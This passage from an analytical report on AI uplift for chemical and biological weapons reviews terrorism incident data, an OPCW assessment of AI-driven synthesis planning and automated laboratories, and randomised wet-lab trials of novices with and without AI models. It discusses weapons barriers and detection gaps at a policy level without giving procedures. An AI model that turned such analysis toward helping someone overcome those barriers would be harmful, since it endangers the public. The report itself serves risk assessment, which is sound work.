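Iraq's programme was much smaller, with about a hundred people, and had fewer specialties to coordinate, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even a team of that size has to fit its members' work together carefully. The evidence about fear is better for Iraq's nuclear programme. Eden and colleagues cite Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics*, which found that scientists and officials in Iraq and Libya feared their dictators and gave them unrealistic reports of progress and timetables. Aum's leaders gave Asahara similar reports.

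Staff deceived three different leaders, across nuclear, chemical and biological work, which suggests the problem has little to do with any particular science. It comes from working in secret for someone who punishes bad news. A person working alone avoids this problem because they have no superior to deceive, but they also have no staff. Some lessons from large programmes therefore apply better than others to the lone user that many AI safety tests are designed around.

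### Counting attempts

Estimating how often non-state actors pursue CBRN weapons, and how far they usually get, requires data on many cases. Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built a database for this purpose called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the database, which then held 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START now maintains it under another name, and *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that it contains 593 events up to 2024.

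The definition of an event is broad. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) sorts events into three levels. "Plot/pursuit" ranges from a group discussing the possibility of a CBRN weapon to a failed attempt to acquire a weapons agent. "Possession" means that the group acquired the agent but did not use it, and "attack" means that the group used it. The database also includes what *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) calls proto-plots, where the sources describe only possible groundwork for a plot, such as a group hiring a scientist with a relevant specialty. Purely criminal cases go into a separate database.

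Coders also grade the evidence for each event. They set aside sources they judge incompetent or biased, then count how many of the rest are independent of one another. An event gets the top credibility grade if it has at least three independent sources, or two with opposing biases. In 2016, just over half of the events reached that grade.

Of the 593 events, 284 (48%) were attacks or attempted attacks. Binder identified deaths from the weapons agent itself in 65 of these, or about one in nine of all recorded events. (His report gives the 65 as 31.3% of attacks, but 65 of 284 is 23%.) The known total over 35 years is 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries. The true numbers are probably higher, because public sources often leave out casualties.

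In these figures, people who start on a CBRN plot get as far as attacking about half the time, but this doesn't show that the barriers are low, because "attack" covers a huge range of events. Breiger and colleagues give the example of two men who sprayed acid at schoolgirls in Kandahar in 2008, blinding two of them. The attack required no chemical skill, yet the database records it as a chemical event alongside Aum's nerve agent attacks. Binder finds that the people behind these events, including many of those who carried out attacks, generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

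The same problem affects the most obvious test of Danzig's contrast. By Binder's percentages, roughly half of the events involving a chemical agent reached an attack or an attempt, compared with about a fifth of those involving a biological agent. Danzig would predict a gap in this direction, but the database was not designed to measure synthesis, and much of the gap may come from chemical attacks in which nobody had to make anything.

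How far plots get also varies widely by group. All 22 events that Binder attributes to anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with 2 of the 22 attributed to the far right. His table labels the percentage of events that were attacks "success", although it includes attempts that hurt nobody. The groups probably differ because they attempted different things, or because their abandoned plans came to light at different rates, rather than because one was so much more capable.

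Averages over such a mixture can mislead, even in careful statistical work. Breiger and colleagues analysed 175 high-credibility events to find out what predicts possessing a weapon rather than only pursuing one. Overall, groups with a religious extremist ideology were less likely to have reached possession. The researchers then broke the regression coefficient into a sum over individual cases to see how much each cluster of similar events contributed. In one cluster, mostly in South Asia between 2007 and 2011, the relationship was reversed. They suspect that the authorities there were watching extremists less closely. If so, the overall result partly reflects policing as well as the groups themselves.

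At least 43% of the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, where armed groups often have more resources and a more stable base than terrorists in hiding. Those attacks are therefore weak evidence of what someone could do in a rented flat with a laptop.

### Missing cases and mixed causes

The 48% figure overstates the true share of plots that reach an attack, because a quietly abandoned plot may leave no record, while an attack usually leaves victims and news reports. If there were one unreported abandoned plot for every event in the database, the true share would be 24%, but nobody knows how many unreported plots there are.

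The American figures give some indication of the size of the problem. In 2014 the database had 88 events in the United States, including 47 attacks. By 2025 it had 125 events, including 49 attacks, so nearly all the net growth was in plots that stopped short of an attack. Perhaps fewer American plots now lead to an attack, but START's researchers also searched for older cases they had missed, and American court records make failed plots unusually easy to find.

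Even large efforts can stay hidden. Neighbours complained about one of Aum's releases and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If Aum had given up in 1993, its biological programme might never have become known, and we would lack the most popular historical example of how difficult bioweapons are. Other groups may have given up without anyone finding out.

Police intervention distorts the figures in the opposite direction, because some of the plots police stopped would have succeeded. In a 2024 talk, summarised in START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, Binder counted 308 failed or abandoned plots. He noted that a high proportion of discoveries came from chance encounters with police and relatively few from informants or undercover agents. He also suspects that surveillance led to more discoveries than the public record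 shows. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* found many cases in which the reason for the discovery was unknown. We can't tell from an arrest alone whether the plotter was weeks from success or had no prospect of it.

Abandoned plots are no easier to interpret. Binder counts 32 of them, and in 12 the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. They may have found the CBRN weapon too hard, or decided that a bomb would serve their purpose with less trouble. Clark and Guarrieri (2020), in *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, used the database to estimate at which stage plots end. Their model had no separate outcome for groups that failed to make a viable weapon, so they counted those cases as abandoned plots. That is reasonable for predicting where plots stop, but it mixes technical failures, the most useful cases for judging difficulty,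 with cases in which people changed their minds.

Information about skill would help, but most of it is missing. START's separate database of individuals has 541 people, and the education level of 393 is unknown. The available data weigh against a simple link between education and harm. Twelve individuals carried out plots that each killed at least five people, all for criminal reasons, and Binder could confirm an advanced education for only one of them. Again, the record does not separate people who made a weapons agent from people who misused an existing substance.

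There have been few serious programmes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Aum's biological effort is a single failure, and a single failure is statistically compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a success rate of up to 95% for similar groups. Historians can learn more by examining why Aum failed, but their argument then depends on how they interpret the causes. In *Globally Aum*, Reader (2012) observes that the cult remained the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services long after its attacks. Analysts who cite Aum for opposite conclusions often rely on the same few interviews.

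### A record from before capable AI

Nearly all of this happened before anyone could ask a model for help. START's database overlaps slightly with the chatbot era, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the data run to June 2024, but it shows no visible surge. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017, and all the attacks recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia.

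This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2023, but it is very little evidence about those of late 2026, which are far more capable. Events are also so rare that a doubling from four a year to eight, for example, could easily be chance, and some cases become public only years later. By the time a rise was clear in these data, the models responsible would probably be several generations old.

Most terrorists have chosen guns, bombs and vehicles, which are familiar and reliable. The historical record reflects that choice as much as the difficulty of the alternatives, and the choice could change if AI encouraged more people to try them. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, warn against exaggerating the threat but expect the potential for a true mass-casualty event to persist, and perhaps grow, partly because new technologies make weapons easier to acquire.

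AI lowers some of the barriers that past programmes faced more than others. Aum's leaders could not safely ask anyone outside the cult for technical advice, and a model now offers a partial substitute. They also feared a police raid, which led them to dismantle their weapons facilities after the 1990 arrests, and that fear would be much the same today.

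## What chemical weapons specialists say about synthesis and automation

Past programmes show how hard making chemical weapons was before capable AI. Assessing what AI changes requires judging which of those difficulties a computer can handle. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty banning these weapons, gave that task to a temporary working group of its Scientific Advisory Board. The group worked through 2025, and its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March.

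Nine of the group's 15 members came from universities or a military academy. The others came from organisations including Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture, a company that makes synthesis software, and the Austrian army's CBRN defence centre. The members knew a great deal about chemistry and the tools, though some also worked for companies with a commercial interest in how regulators see those tools. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees were so useful because they had worked in weapons programmes, and the published list of the group's members mentions no such experience.

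The full group met three times in person and held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year. Members read published research and heard 26 presentations, half from invited experts. Much of their report is about how the OPCW itself could use AI, for instance to process governments' declarations or train inspectors. One of four subgroups dealt with synthesis and automation, and its chapter fills 16 of about 120 pages.

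The whole group agreed on the findings by consensus. This gives them some authority, but consensus also tends to hide disagreement, and the synthesis chapter contains no probabilities or minority views. Members used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine their contributions into draft text, but made the final decisions themselves.

### Why illicit synthesis has been hard

According to the group, people who wanted to make highly toxic chemicals illegally have historically needed extensive tacit knowledge and faced barriers to accessing starting materials, specialised equipment and supply chains. The tacit knowledge comes from experience troubleshooting a process, improving it, and scaling it up from a small trial.

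This list is sensible and fits Aum's history reasonably well. But the sentence cites no source and doesn't rank the barriers, so a reader can't tell how far along someone with excellent advice but no materials would be.

The list also describes an outsider better than an insider. A chemist working in industry already has much of the experience and uses specialised equipment every day, but colleagues and employers may notice what they are doing. The group's sentence omits detection, though the OPCW's inspections depend on it.

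Experience is the only one of these barriers that consists mainly of knowledge, so a chatbot seems most likely to help there. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, by late 2025 every leading model the institute had tested was outscoring human experts on written questions about failed experiments. A good answer to such a question could save a chemist weeks of work.

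### Software that plans a synthesis

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They identify simpler molecules that could produce it, then do the same for each of those, until they reach substances they can obtain. Planning software automates this search by learning patterns from large databases of known reactions and using them to propose complete routes. Related programs predict whether a given reaction will succeed.

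The OPCW group thinks this software reduces the time and expertise that planning takes and could weaken controls on materials. It recommends that the OPCW use similar tools to find gaps in those controls first. Because suppliers differ in how carefully they check their customers, the group also wants the OPCW to keep a current list of suppliers and make sure they know about the treaty.

A proposed route is a prediction until someone tries it. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) describes one such attempt that the group heard about. Mariella Steinöcker used six planning programs to find ways to make two treaty-controlled precursors, which are chemicals used to make other chemicals. The work was for a master's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, in cooperation with the Austrian army's CBRN defence centre. The programs proposed 34 routes. She assessed these on paper for feasibility,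 safety, cost and the skill required, and concluded that several needed only basic laboratory skills. She then selected four for laboratory tests. Some of the reactions gave the intended product, and others failed.

This is the most direct evidence the group had on whether computer-generated plans work in practice, but it is limited. Steinöcker chose small molecules that are comparatively easy to make, which favoured the programs. Nobody attempted the same task without the software, so the results cannot show uplift. A chemistry student with a good library might have done as well or better. The thesis also stopped at precursors and did not test the later stages of making a weapon.

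Still, the gap between the paper assessment and the laboratory results shows that a route can look easy to a trained chemist and then fail when someone tries it. Anyone who grades AI-written plans without carrying them out could likewise overrate or underrate them. Steinöcker concluded that practical problems limit the programs for now, but that the programs are improving and becoming easier to get.

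Experts who met in Shanghai in June 2025 thought that the full effect of AI on the chemical industry had yet to appear, according to OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). They saw some immediate benefits, mainly in research and development, but expected the rest to take longer because the industry is so complex. This suggests that better planning does not quickly make production easier, even for companies with trained staff, legal supplies and a financial incentive to speed it up. The comparison with an attacker is imperfect, because companies must meet safety and quality standards that an attacker would ignore.

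### Laboratories that customers use from a distance

A remotely operated laboratory, often called a cloud laboratory, runs experiments for customers who send digital instructions over the web. Robots and automated instruments carry out the experiments, and the customer gets the data back. Drug developers and materials scientists use these services to run many experiments quickly or to avoid buying expensive equipment. A RAND paper that the OPCW group reviewed identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories.

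Customers of a cloud laboratory do not need to own equipment and need much less manual skill. The group worries that someone could combine such a laboratory with planning software and, in principle, design a complex molecule and have it made without handling any chemicals. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment would then see only part of the activity.

The provider would see much more, because all the physical work happens on its premises and it can keep a record of every instruction. Its staff could be exposed to a toxic product, so they have a strong reason to query an unusual order. But the group does not assume that every provider will be careful, and it wants the OPCW to encourage customer checks and procedures for spotting suspicious requests. A cloud laboratory therefore lowers the barriers of skill and equipment, and protection depends more on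 how carefully the provider checks its customers and their orders.

The group also expects evidence of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use software and online services, as well as in what they buy. It recommends that the OPCW work with governments on a list of warning signs. This could make some attempts easier to detect than in the past, since a person working alone at a bench leaves no digital record of each step, but it would not help with software that people run on their own computers.

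### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory also uses robots, but software decides what they do next. The system runs an experiment, measures the result, changes the experiment and runs it again, with little human involvement. In ordinary research, this can greatly speed up the search for a better material or process.

Of the technologies the group reviewed, self-driving laboratories are the most directly relevant to experience. Much of what a chemist learns from years at the bench comes from adjusting a process and seeing what happens, and these laboratories can do some of that themselves. Researchers used to build each system for a particular project, but manufacturers now offer more standard parts, and some laboratories let people use their systems remotely. According to a review the group cited, cost, intellectual property, and safety and security concerns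 make the technology's future hard to predict.

At its September 2025 meeting, the subgroup on synthesis agreed that these laboratories were still used mainly for research and development. For reasons of cost, safety and scale, making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human intervention and expertise. The members thought this limited "the immediate risk of misuse", according to the OPCW.

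The chapter published six months later does not repeat that judgement. It says that automated laboratories are most common in advanced research settings and cites a review that found the security concerns manageable, but it puts more weight on the declining need for human expertise. The members may have become more worried, or they may have thought that a report meant to prompt action should concentrate on the risks. Either way, the September statement is the group's clearest assessment of how much these laboratories matter now.

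At the same meeting, a pharmaceutical company described a system that leads its staff, including non-experts, through a chemical synthesis step by step. Members of the group noted that the system makes synthesis more approachable, but that the initial design still requires expertise. The operator needs little tacit knowledge because specialists have already used theirs to design the process. To help someone working alone in the same way, a general-purpose model would have to do the specialists' design work as well as provide the instructions.

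The group's broader claims about expertise have less support. It says that AI and automation may "deskill" complex tasks, but the paper it cites is about AI and synthetic biology, not chemistry. It also describes AI agents that pursue a broad goal for long periods and work out solutions with minimal guidance, but it cites no source for this and gives no example of an agent that has carried out a difficult synthesis.

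### Predicting that a molecule is toxic

According to the OPCW, Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that a commercial drug-discovery model had generated tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be very toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

A toxicity prediction is an estimate of how a molecule would affect the body. It doesn't show whether anyone can make the molecule, in what quantity, or whether it would last long enough to use. The prediction may also be wrong, and only testing can confirm it. Someone who has only a predicted structure would still have to overcome every barrier on the group's list to produce the chemical.

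Most attackers have little need for new molecules. Governments had known about sarin for decades before Aum used it, and the cult's serious difficulties began after it had decided what to make. New molecules matter more to the OPCW, whose inspectors have to recognise whatever they find. The group recommends that the OPCW use similar models to prepare for unfamiliar chemicals, which is reasonable even if nobody ever makes most of the molecules the models predict.

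### No public trial of hands-on chemistry

The OPCW group reviewed the literature and made expert judgements, but it did not measure uplift. Most of the technical reviews it cites describe what the tools can do for researchers, who already have training, colleagues and working laboratories. They are good evidence that the tools are useful in research, but much weaker evidence that the tools would help an untrained person working in secret. The group is suitably cautious. It says that AI may lower barriers, but does not estimate by how much, for whom or by when.

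The group also paid more attention to specialised chemistry software than to the general-purpose chatbots that most uplift studies test. Its mandate ended in December 2025, and it warned that AI was changing too fast for any one-off assessment to stay adequate for long. Its description of the barriers should stay accurate for longer than its description of the tools.

A controlled trial would be better evidence, but no public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people with hands-on chemistry. Education researchers may have run something similar in teaching laboratories, but the laboratory trials in weapons-risk research are in biology, including the one by Hong and colleagues and the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Gupta and colleagues included chemistry and found no technical uplift, but their participants only wrote plans.

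The UK AI Security Institute may have relevant unpublished results. It says that in its internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not say whether the tasks were in chemistry or biology, how many people took part, or how people without a model did. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret. The model may have helped, but more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, and people who got further may have had more to ask about.

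Newer tests use more realistic simulations. In *ChemDeduce* (2026), a benchmark from November, models try to identify unknown chemicals by running experiments in a simulated laboratory. A model has to decide what to do next and interpret the results, which is closer to real work than answering questions. But the laboratory consists entirely of text, so the benchmark cannot test whether a person could carry out the model's instructions.

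A chemistry trial should be feasible, because students routinely make harmless compounds in teaching laboratories and many of these syntheses could serve as proxy tasks. Chemistry graduates might be the most useful participants, since Danzig's remark about following a recipe was about trained chemists. Researchers could give everyone the same procedure for a harmless compound, but give only half of them access to an AI model, to see whether it helps when something goes wrong.

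## Trials with novices in a real laboratory

Biology has had a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, but chemistry has not. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models at the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even with 153 participants, the trial was too small to settle whether the models helped.

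### How the trial worked

Together, the five tasks were a harmless stand-in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement task that opened later. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks.

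Participants received a goal for each task but no method. Staff trained them in safety, then left them to work alone. They could make as many attempts as they could fit into 39 four-hour sessions, but they were not allowed to study the subject at home. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before finding out which group they were in. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

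An independent statistician assigned people to the groups at random. Participants worked under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups, so the scientists who judged a sample did not know whether its maker had used a model. Without this precaution, assessors who hope for a certain result can favour it in borderline cases without noticing. The team also registered its main outcome in advance, which stopped it from choosing a more striking one afterwards. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before it knew who had been in which group.

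These precautions are especially welcome because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, and AI companies benefit from a finding of little uplift. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the funders had no authority over the design, and it would be hard to bias a result that blinded assessors produced from physical samples.

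Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

### What the two groups achieved

The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. A risk ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
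|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains how this can happen. The main outcome requires three successes, so very few people achieve it, and one or two lucky people can change the result.

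The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell culture task. If models made no difference, a gap this large in favour of AI users would appear by chance about 6% of the time, just above the conventional cut-off of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, with 79.7% of AI users succeeding against 62.5% of the others, and the chance fell below the cut-off. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. A real effect seems likely, but the evidence isn't strong, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without tightening the cut-off and used a test that looked only for a benefit. A test that also looked for harm would have raised the 6% to roughly 10%.

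For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more AI users than internet users reached the step. (Active Site counts 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.) These results aren't independent, because people have to pass one step to reach the next. A group that starts more tasks will therefore tend to stay ahead at the later steps even if models don't help there. Models might well help most with starting, because a beginner who doesn't know what to search for can ask one. A more careful analysis, which used only the furthest step each person reached, estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

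Models seem to have helped with cell culture, while more than 80% of both groups failed at DNA assembly. This was nearly the reverse of what the team had planned for. When it worked out how many people to recruit, it assumed that models would raise success at DNA assembly from 58.5% to 85.5% and barely change cell culture (53% to 58%). That was a natural guess, because DNA assembly involves a good deal of computer work, where advice should help most, while people traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor.

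Over half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or an AI model, which is evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge.

Participants were lukewarm about the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like. Between the second week and the last, AI users lost some of their confidence that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

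People who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture, whereas heavier users did do better in the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies of novices. The amount of use varied greatly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Scores on a reasoning test predicted success at cell culture better than the amount of use did. People who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly twice the odds of succeeding, about the same difference as access to the models made.

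### Four finishers against five

Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them. Taken literally, the risk ratio of 0.79 means that models made people about a fifth less likely to finish. But if two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, which would have suggested that models help slightly. The confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the completion rate without models to more than two and a half times that rate.

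"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with AI doubling the share of novices who finish. Suppose the true rates are 4% without a model and 8% with one. Groups of this size would then contain, on average, about three finishers and six. The AI group would still have fewer finishers by chance in roughly one trial in ten. That is unlikely, but researchers would not normally reject a hypothesis because of a one-in-ten result.

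A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power and recruited enough people to reach it, assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rate they saw, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling. It would therefore miss a real doubling nearly two times in three. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take about 350 people in each group.

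The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points than about the ratio. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them, and the median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The trial rules out that 15-point gain, though the forecast ratio of 2.25 is still inside the interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but they could still be right about how much a model multiplies that number.

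The virologists among them were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have predicted accurately on many subjects, expected 8% and 16%. Each group was small, so the ranking may be due to chance. But the virologists may have made the same mistake as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's weapons scientists, who at first thought their work would be easy to repeat.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For finishing all three core tasks, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because it also draws on results from tasks at which more people succeeded.

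This kind of borrowing is reasonable if models help about equally with every task, but the DNA results suggest they may not. The team also adopted this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened its original one. Still, the pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped novices modestly, and that a very large effect is unlikely.

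### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The modest effect is puzzling because *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices gained far more from models on computer-based tasks. The obvious explanation is that novices lack practical skill, and the original records for DNA assembly seemed to support this.

That task starts with a planning step on a computer, where participants work out which of the supplied materials to use and how. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones, according to the trial's records. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task. At face value, 44 people passed the planning step and then failed at the bench.

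Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, compared those records with the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people had requested several options, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The team therefore recoded the step according to what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong materials, and four had the right materials but used the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable approach, and 12 of them succeeded.

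The number of people who failed despite a workable approach therefore falls from 44 to 17. The other 31 made their last attempt with a plan that no amount of skill could have made work. Transcripts of their conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice at this step, so part of the blame lies with the models rather than the participants' lab skills. Hong and colleagues had also seen signs of this. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

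The models may not have caused all 31. Some participants probably left out information the model needed or misunderstood a correct answer. A more experienced user might have got better advice from the same model.

Of the 29 people who found a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" that. The 29 were not a random sample, so the figure is an imperfect estimate of manual success. They may have been more able or more careful than the rest, which would also have helped them at the bench and would make 41% too high for the group as a whole. But some may have found the right approach only after weeks on a wrong one, with little time left to carry it out, which would make 41% too low. They could also consult a model during the practical work, so the figure reflects both skill and advice. With so few people,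 the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Even if 41% is right, good advice at this step would not have been enough for most people. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. Doubling the success rate would be an important result, but two-thirds of the group would still have failed. We also can't tell how many of the extra people who succeeded would have finished all three core tasks.

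The recoded figures cover only the AI group, so we can't tell from them whether the models' bad advice left people worse off than a search engine would have, or merely no better off. The internet group faced the same choice without a model and did slightly better at the task overall.

SecureBio's scientists had already argued that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, so the reanalysis matched what they would have expected. But it is mostly a count of what participants wrote in their notebooks, which leaves fairly little room for interpretation.

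Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models avoid several of the old mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Handling such questions may matter as much as avoiding the mistakes, because beginners often don't know what to ask or which details to include. The team expects that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems plausible, but they infer it from the models' better answers, and 17 people failed in the lab even with a workable approach.

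### Watching people work

Notebooks and transcripts contain only what people wrote down. The small pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also had observers in the room. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each could try twice.

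On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group. A final test confirmed the product for two of the three in the internet group and three of the four in the AI group. The text lists only one success in the internet group's second attempts, but the record for each participant shows two. A difference of one person is far too small to count as evidence of uplift. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so some people might not have finished alone.

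Hardly anyone finished in the larger trial, while most people did at Los Alamos. Both outcomes make uplift hard to detect, because there are few people whose result a model could change. A trial is most likely to detect a difference when roughly half of the comparison group succeeds, and cell culture was the task closest to that in the larger trial.

The observations from Los Alamos are more useful than the numbers. While designing the study, the researchers let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, because they thought beginners would find this easier than reading. The volunteers found it distracting and generally ended up relying on text. They also repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve these problems, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

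A written biology test would miss all of these faults, because a model can describe a procedure perfectly and still be wrong about the machine the user has. But developers can fix such faults, and the models in the pilot are now old, so the observations are better evidence of the kinds of trouble a novice can have with a model than of how much trouble remains in late 2026.

The Los Alamos team concludes that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on how uplift happens. It recommends dividing a procedure into segments, so that people can attempt a later one even if they failed an earlier one. This would have improved the larger trial, where participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Some of the people counted as failing at virus production never had a chance to try it.

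The team is right about the value of observation, but abandoning significance tests would go too far. An observer can see a model confuse someone, but not what that person would have done without it. Only a comparison group can show that, and it has to be large enough to give a clear answer. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND shows how the two approaches can work together. The trial showed that models had not helped much with DNA assembly, and the notebooks and transcripts helped explain why.

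### Would a different trial have found more?

Most participants in the larger trial were undergraduates, who received hourly pay and a completion bonus. They were not determined attackers, but low motivation was probably not the main problem, since 84% of participants attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. They did not lack ability either, as those who took the reasoning test scored about one standard deviation above the general average. Random assignment should also have made the two groups similar in motivation and ability.

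A more serious worry is that the trial measured the average effect, while the danger comes from a rare novice who is unusually able and persistent. Models may help that person more or less than they help most people. Hong and colleagues looked for types of participants who benefited more and found none, but they could only check this for cell culture, and they had too few participants to detect any but large differences.

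The trial was also short. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks, while someone working alone might keep going for a year. The AI group had generally got further when the trial stopped, so with more time it might have finished more of the work than the internet group. The internet group might equally have caught up, because part of the AI group's advantage was speed, which matters less without a deadline. A longer trial would help to settle this, and would probably also give clearer results by raising the completion rate in both groups.

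In other respects, the participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be. They had a stocked laboratory, they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, and their DNA task was simpler than the usual kind. But the trial may still have underestimated uplift, because joining the tasks takes planning, and Anthropic's reviewers have found recent models very strong at planning.

The age of the models is now the biggest limitation. When the trial began, the best models available to participants included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended. METR (2026), in an essay by one of the trial's authors, points out that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. The essay therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, to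 check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every model still predict what people can do.

Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. This trial occupied four people for over a year. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than its figure for one leading set of biology questions, and most of the costs would stay the same if researchers added another model.

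Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial, but no public repeat with newer models seems to have appeared. The best laboratory evidence on AI uplift therefore concerns models well over a year old. After seeing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected a repeat to give similar ones. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. But they made those predictions before the reanalysis appeared, so they did not know how many failures in the DNA task began with an unworkable plan.

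### The case for testing trained people

Some critics would object that novices are the wrong people to test, because trained people already have the practical skills and can catch more of a model's errors. A trained biologist might well have noticed that those 31 people's plans could not work. Hong and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may explain why models have sped up professional researchers' work but helped novices much less.

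If this is right, novice trials could keep giving reassuring results long after models have begun to help more capable people. A government that waited for novices to succeed would then act too late.

On the other hand, trained people can already do more without a model, so a model may help them less. There are also far fewer trained biologists than novices, though still many. The overall danger depends partly on how many people have both the training and the wish to do harm, which no laboratory trial can measure.

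The novice trial can't show whether experience changes how much people gain from the models. In cell culture, participants with more biology experience seemed to gain slightly less, but the estimate was so uncertain that they may have gained more. None of the participants had much experience. The median score on the survey of laboratory experience was 3 out of 30 in one group and 4 in the other.

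A trial with trained people could be easier to interpret because more of them would finish. If 40% of the comparison group completed the core tasks, a trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. METR wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now. A trial that gave biology graduates an established procedure would avoid the difficulty of defining success at something new. It would show whether models help people who already have laboratory experience, though not whether they help experts create something new. Active Site suggests extending its method to chemical synthesis and to PhD students, whom no public laboratory trial appears to have tested.

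## Studies in which experts grade written plans

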